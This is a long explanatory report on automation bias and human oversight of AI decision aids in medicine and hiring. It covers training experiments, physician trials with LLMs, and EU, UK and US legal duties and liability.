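A course for users could begin with what the developer trained the system to predict, because the name on the screen can mislead. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about how well the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool worked, partly because they defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

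The definition of sepsis greatly affects the numbers. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A nurse told that "11% of alerts are right" therefore needs to know what counted as right. Recruiters likewise need to know what "recommended" means. In the pymetrics system, it means that an applicant plays games the way current staff do.

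Staff also need to know which inputs a model uses. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a high score could partly reflect that a doctor already suspected an infection. A nurse who saw the order and then the alert might treat the alert as independent evidence of infection, although it added little to the evidence from the order.

The course would next cover where the system fails. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within hospitals for the second version. When they compared a reading from the eight hours before sepsis with another reading, the model scored the pre-sepsis reading higher 90% of the time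 in the emergency department, 82% on the wards and 76% in intensive care. Intensive care staff should therefore give its scores less weight than emergency department staff do.

Teaching staff to interpret AI output makes sense, but there is little direct evidence that people make better decisions after learning it. Researchers have instead tested a general warning, which did badly.

### Practice on planted errors

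In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people about automation failures with having them experience such failures. They trained 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of its output by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs.

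The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute session how many they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The latter group had also checked the system more often while the alarm was quiet (19 clicks a minute against 14). Each group had only about ten people, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

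When the aid missed another fault later in the test, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The first group had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. On a hospital ward, learning this way would mean harm to a patient, and staff might not learn at all if nobody told them about the miss.

The training did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful while the alarm was quiet. People seem to learn which part of a system they can't trust and keep trusting the rest.

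Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), found some evidence that seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis can reduce commission errors. In their experiment with 88 students on a similar simulator, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the students who had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session (4.5%) followed the last one, compared with nine of those who hadn't (20.4%). Nearly all of the difference came from students who had worked with the aid for only half an hour, among whom none of those who had seen the early failure followed the last diagnosis and six of the others did. Among students who had worked with it for two hours, the numbers were two and three, so the benefit may wear off quickly. In the two-hour groups, students who had seen the early failure still checked slightly more of the relevant readings (97% against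 92%).

Training on planted errors should therefore include both incorrect ratings and missing alarms. A triage nurse would practise on patients whose urgency the software has rated too low and on patients for whom an alarm should have sounded but didn't.

Planted errors won't help everyone. Five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at it without taking it in, like the pilots who remembered signals that had never appeared. Teaching people only to open the right screens would not help these students. A trainer could ask them to state each reading and say whether it fits the diagnosis.

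*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is hard to reconcile with Manzey's own two experiments unless "prevented" means "eliminated". In both experiments, experiencing automation failures reduced errors, at least at first, but some people kept making them.

The simulators also leave out the risk of under-reliance. Their gauges were always accurate, so extra checking could only waste time. A nurse has no such gauge, and if she practises on cases where half the advice is wrong, she may override far too often when she returns to a system that is right six times in seven. A trainer could include many errors at first to show what they look like, then give a run of cases with about the real error rate. At one error in seven, 42 cases would contain six. The trainer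 should count both the right advice the nurse rejects and the wrong advice she accepts, so that the course doesn't reward her for being too suspicious.

### Feedback on overrides

Staff could also learn from their own past decisions. About once a month, a nurse could review the cases where she overrode the software and what happened to those patients. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends a related system that lets doctors report the AI's errors with little extra work, but this recommendation is not based on a test.

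The experimental support for feedback is indirect. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback, but they were also paid for accuracy. Bahner and colleagues gave feedback as part of their training, so it may partly explain the fall in omission errors.

A single person's record is also easy to over-interpret. Suppose a nurse overrides the software 40 times on whether a patient is urgent, and is right 24 times. That 60% success rate suggests she is improving on the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so she could be making its decisions slightly worse. Pooling a whole team's overrides and sorting them by type of patient would be more useful. The nurses might learn that they are usually right about confused older people but usually wrong about young people with chest pain.

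The record should include some cases where the nurse agreed with the software, since she may have accepted its mistakes. Reviewers should also judge her decision on what she could have known at the time. A patient with mild symptoms and normal readings may turn out to have a rare disease, and if reviewers count it against her, she will start rating everyone as urgent.

In hiring, an override produces feedback only if it leads to a hire, so a recruiter could have a list of successful hunches and no record of the people she was wrong to reject. An employer could at least tell her how often a second recruiter, reviewing blind, agreed with her overrides.

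### Regular work without AI

Regular unaided work is meant to preserve skill, but the colonoscopy studies provide only weak evidence that it does. The Polish doctors worked without AI for nearly half of their patients during the period when their detection rate fell. If the AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill after doctors had used AI for a whole series of patients, so it is uncertain whether AI use causes such a loss. Neither study compared doctors who had scheduled unaided practice with doctors who didn't.

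Unaided work also has a drawback when the AI is good. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If those figures hold in ordinary practice, a hospital that switched off the AI for 100 patients to give its doctors practice would miss adenomas in about 9 to 14 more of them. Doctors can instead practise without AI on recorded cases, where nobody's care depends on the result. At triage, nurses can get the same kind of practice by answering before they see the AI's answer.

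It is harder to decide when trainees should start using AI. In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) argue against keeping it from them. They compare AI to the scope guide, a display that shows the position of the instrument inside the bowel. Trainees learn to combine the display with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it isn't there. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a scope guide shows where the instrument is and leaves the doctor to find the polyps. Lei and colleagues also warn that using AI too early could make trainees dependent on it, and they call for studies to establish when to introduce it.

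### Two trials of trained physicians

Two trials in Pakistan gave physicians AI training and then tested them with an LLM. Neither trial measured the effect of the training, though people could easily take one as proof that training fails and the other as proof that it works.

In the first study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

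The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given some wrong advice also named the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%).

Only half of the cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the others, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

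The result shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it can't show that the training failed, because everyone had taken the course. The trained physicians lost 14 points. The course would have prevented half of the harm if untrained physicians had lost 28 points, and none of it if they had also lost 14. When a trial lacks the comparison group it needs, Sánchez grades results like this one as a source of hypotheses, his second-lowest grade for empirical claims.

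Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong laboratory report or gets bad advice from a colleague also does worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a person or a textbook, so it can't rule this out. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports their view, since wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a radiologist rather than an AI.

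The objection affects what a hospital should teach, though the errors are just as dangerous to patients either way. A course on LLMs should help if physicians trust ChatGPT too much because they misunderstand LLMs. But if they are easily led by any confident suggestion, they need practice in testing a diagnosis against the facts of the case more than they need to know how a language model works.

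The second trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomised 60 trained physicians to work with or without an LLM, alongside the usual reference sources. They too had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

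The paper concludes that this underlines a critical need for AI education. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of having an LLM, not of being trained to use one. Physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in the American trial by Goh and colleagues, but the difference between the two trials may not be due to training. The physicians in the American trial scored 74% without the LLM, so they had much less room to improve, and the model and time limit were also different.

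The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it (5.5 to 17.5). Some of them must have rejected good suggestions or never asked for them. Together, the trials suggest that trained physicians can still rely on an LLM too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. A course that only warned them about errors would address only the over-reliance. On-screen cues might help more than extra teaching, since accuracy ratings beside each recommendation helped physicians who already had AI training.

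A hospital could make the missing comparison with little extra work when it introduces a course. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would take the course one month and the rest the next. In between, everyone would work through the same cases, with a realistic mix of right and wrong AI advice. If the trained staff didn't do better overall, the hospital could change the course before it took up more staff time.

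### Current courses

Professional bodies have started to write curricula without waiting for such evidence. For the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (2026), set out six statements:

1. Doctors who use AI should already be competent at standard endoscopy.
2. They should understand the basic concepts of AI well enough to evaluate a tool.
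3. Courses should combine AI literacy with practice on approved systems.
4. Doctors should know about the biases that affect their use of AI, including automation bias and algorithm aversion.
5. Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions.
6. Departments should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce a system.

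The literacy part may cover how machine learning works, data quality, how to interpret performance measures, and the system's limits. Mori and colleagues admit that nobody has defined the minimum a doctor needs to know, and suggest that experience with a particular tool may matter more than theory. They do not recommend when trainees should start.

All six statements passed the required 80% agreement in the first round of an anonymous vote, and the third received 99%. The vote shows that specialists think the advice is sensible, but not that it works. There weren't enough prospective studies to grade, so the society issued the statements as expert opinion. The sixth is probably the most valuable, because a department that follows it will find out whether its doctors are getting better or worse. Lei and colleagues would also track other measures, such as the number of false alarms, and add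 simulations in which the doctor and the AI disagree. Those simulations would bring the curriculum closer to the training that worked for Bahner and colleagues.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried a short exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students, less accurate for 26 and equally accurate for the other 94.

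Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change had improved their answers. No group skipped the lecture, so the exercise doesn't show whether the lecture helped. It does give a teacher something valuable to discuss, because each of the 26 students can see the better answer she gave up.

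None of these programmes is for recruiters. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions for engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students. Each session includes half an hour of theory, 90 minutes of group work on a realistic case and a discussion. Participants learn to spot ethical problems in a system and choose measures to deal with them. That could help someone buying a hiring tool, but interpreting one applicant's score is a different skill.

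The evidence from hiring is thin and not very encouraging. The manager in the ICO's case study had been trained to review every score, but she still only glanced at the red scores before rejecting those candidates. In the University of Washington experiment, taking an implicit association test before the task made choices up to 13 points less stereotypical, but the test doesn't teach anyone to interpret a ranking. An employer legally required to provide AI literacy training could settle for a slide show and never learn whether its recruiters interpret scores any better.

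An employer or professional body could train recruiters and test them properly using résumés like Dell'Acqua's, which come with a right answer for every applicant. Recruiters would rate each applicant, see a score that is sometimes wrong, and decide whether to change their rating. They would then find out at once whether they were right.

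## Legal duties of human oversight and whether they work

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has imposed a staff training duty on any organisation that uses AI at work, including employers and clinics. It originally required them to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened this duty in July 2026 because of the burden on smaller firms. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

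*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends recording the training's content, length and participants, and evaluating whether the training met its objectives. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can be a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

### What the AI Act asks of the person who decides

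The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and systems that triage emergency patients.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, usually the company that develops the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

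- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- interrupt the system or stop it safely

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the employer or clinic. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. A recruiter arguably lacks that authority if she needs her manager's permission to depart from a ranking, and arguably lacks support if she has 400 applications to review in a morning. The deployer must also monitor the system, and tell applicants or patients when it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

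Neither article sets a minimum for how many of the software's errors the overseer should catch. The duty on automation bias is only to help people stay aware of it, and a warning did little to help the students in the spacecraft simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the Act's focus on providers, since over-reliance depends partly on the setting in which people use a system. A vendor can't control, for example, how many patients a nurse has to see in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that deployers as well as providers should be accountable.

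The Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must usually verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act gives applicants and patients no equivalent protection.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

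A triage system could belong to both groups if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The amended article that sets the dates has no rule for this overlap, so a hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices if the law on those devices already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where the limits apply.

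Many older systems will be exempt for longer. Suppose a vendor sells the first copy of a screening tool in November 2027. A private employer could buy the same tool in 2029 without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as nobody has significantly changed its design. Vendors often update software, so how long a tool stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

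### When the score is already the decision

Until then, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but someone who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

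In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "reject". A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

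The court wanted to close a gap in these rules. The bank couldn't explain to the woman how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA could, but the rules would not have required it to.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA case seems to apply to hiring, since hiring also involves a contract. If an employer rejects almost everyone who scores below a cutoff in a vendor's software, the vendor may legally be making the decision, even though a manager signs each rejection. Nobody yet knows how heavily an employer must rely on the score for this to be so. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

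How often staff follow the AI's scores may matter in court. Agreement alone can't prove over-reliance, but a careful recruiter still needs some other way to show that she considered each applicant.

In a Dutch court case, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't explained what they were qualified to judge. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes "meaningful human involvement" in a decision a statutory test.

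### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22. In 2026, California's legislature passed a similar rule for existing employees, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill was still awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature in September, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). If signed, from July 2027 it would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. A person would have to make the final decision, with corroborating evidence.

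If the system was the main evaluator, workers could also ask to see the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The rule doesn't cover hiring. An earlier version did, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting to what he called "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

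The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other things. In "Null Compliance", Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them. The ICO's experience suggests many employers would overestimate how much their managers decide.

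In US health care, some decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on these conditions. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software merely for giving a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

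The FDA's test for exempting software from device regulation is whether a clinician could review its reasoning, so a vendor can pass even if busy clinicians rarely do the review. The FDA remains stricter about urgent decisions because a clinician may not have time to review the reasoning, which makes emergency triage tools more likely to stay regulated as devices.

### What official reviewers have done

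Poland's job centres show that giving staff formal power to override software may change little. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Counsellors could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. It blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Nobody compared the profiles with correct answers, so we can't tell how many the counsellors should have changed. But the low figure and the reasons together suggest weak review.

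Doctors can be just as perfunctory. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off batches of claims that software had marked for denial. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical claim. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system.

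The best evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a call. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

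This was an observational study of one office, but it involved real decisions. The hotline staff had their own information because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A triage nurse is in a similar position, but a manager looking at a column of red scores has no such information unless she opens the applications.

### Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green (2022), in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes things worse by reassuring everyone that a flawed tool is safe. An agency can then point to the person reviewing the tool's output when it might otherwise have had to defend the tool, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

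Green would require a government agency to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and then that tests support the proposed form of oversight. The public could review this evidence before the agency used the tool. Private employers have no comparable public review, but they could still produce this evidence.

Green's argument depends on how badly people oversee algorithms, and the evidence is more mixed than the conclusion implies. The Allegheny staff caught some errors. In other settings, people working with AI did better than the AI alone, particularly where they were already better judges than the AI. But an employer can't assume that its own reviewers oversee AI well, so Green's demand for tests is reasonable.

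In "Humans in the Loop", Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) give several reasons for involving a person besides correcting errors. The person may also be there to justify the decision, to treat the people it affects with dignity, or to be accountable for it. By this standard, a reviewer can be worth having even if she doesn't improve accuracy. Job seekers in the survey by Wang and colleagues seemed to agree, since they valued human review about as much when the software made fewer mistakes.

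The case for human review is strongest when an applicant requests it, because he can tell the reviewer something the software didn't know, such as that his game-based assessment crashed or that he spent a two-year gap in his CV caring for his mother. The case is much weaker when a manager signs off rejections in bulk, because she hears from none of the applicants and may be unable to explain any of the decisions.

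Appeals also leave most of a bad tool's mistakes uncorrected. Suppose it wrongly rejects 100 people, five of them ask for a review and four succeed. The other 96 stay rejected, and the employer may take the four successes as proof that its safeguards work. A right to review is worth having, but it doesn't replace the evidence that Green asks for.

### Who is liable

The AI Act doesn't cover whether a hospital must compensate a patient whom a nurse under-triaged on the software's advice. In England, that still depends on ordinary negligence law. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a clinician isn't negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did. The later Bolitho case added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

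In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the statement means that the Bolam test for clinical negligence still applies and that NHS trusts using AI have a "non-delegable" duty of care. A trust therefore can't escape liability to a patient by handing part of the patient's care to a software company.

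NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, expects claims to be brought against the hospital far more often than against the developer. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* lists questions that might arise in a claim: whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply her own judgement, whether she used it as her training and the regulator's approval required, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations.

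The guidance, last updated in September 2026, doesn't give the number of AI claims and notes that case law hasn't yet clarified the standard of care. It asks hospitals to report potential claims early because AI is "still relatively novel from a claims perspective". There is no public record here for estimating how often over-reliance leads to a claim.

According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society argues that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for defective AI systems because the law doesn't clearly treat them as products. The society protects its members against claims, so it has an interest in the answer, but the legal gap looks real. In NHS care, NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence involving AI, even when staff use a tool the hospital hasn't approved, so the financial risk there falls mainly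 on the NHS.

Fear of liability could increase over-reliance on AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors in the US a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow an AI's positive finding even when she doubts it. The mock jurors were members of the public who read a short description and heard no expert evidence, but hospital lawyers may well still advise doctors to follow such findings.

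In the United States, vendors of hiring software may share employers' liability for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. In 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She hasn't decided whether the software discriminated. As in SCHUFA, a company that supplies scores may not be able to defend itself by arguing that its customers made the decisions.

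### Records that would show a real review

Many employers can't prove who oversees their AI, or how. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that firms tend to offer an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart names the person responsible but doesn't show what they did. The following records would be more useful.

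| Record | What it can help show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Her own answer, entered before she saw the software's | Whether the software changed her mind | She may enter a careless guess if she expects to revise it |
| Overrides and what happened afterwards | Whether her disagreements improved decisions | Rejected applicants have no outcome |
| Reasons for following or overriding | Which facts she considered | She can paste the same phrase every time |
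| Time spent on each case | Whether she had time to read it | She may leave a file open without reading it |
| The software's version and what the screen displayed | What she could have known | It says nothing about her attention |
| Test cases with known errors | How many errors she catches | She may recognise the tests |

The time a reviewer spends on decisions is most useful for showing that no real review took place. A manager who rejects 120 applicants in ten minutes has spent an average of five seconds on each, even if her job description requires her to review them properly.

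NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record how staff considered an AI's output, and any reasons for following or overriding it. Many systems could easily require a reason only after an override. Agreeing with the software would then be the quickest way to finish a case, which would encourage the over-reliance that the record is meant to help detect. A clinic could avoid this by asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases, including those where the nurse and the software agreed.

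Test cases give the most direct evidence of whether human oversight works. An employer could mix made-up applications with planted scoring errors in with the real ones. If a team catches 14 of 20 errors, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. If it catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. A hospital shouldn't plant false readings among real patients, but it can test nurses on past cases away from the triage desk. Both tests should also include cases where the AI's advice is correct.

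The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. That minimum is short compared with the three years patients in England usually have to bring a negligence claim after learning of the harm. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the only evidence of what a nurse saw on her screen, which might have helped either the patient or the nurse.
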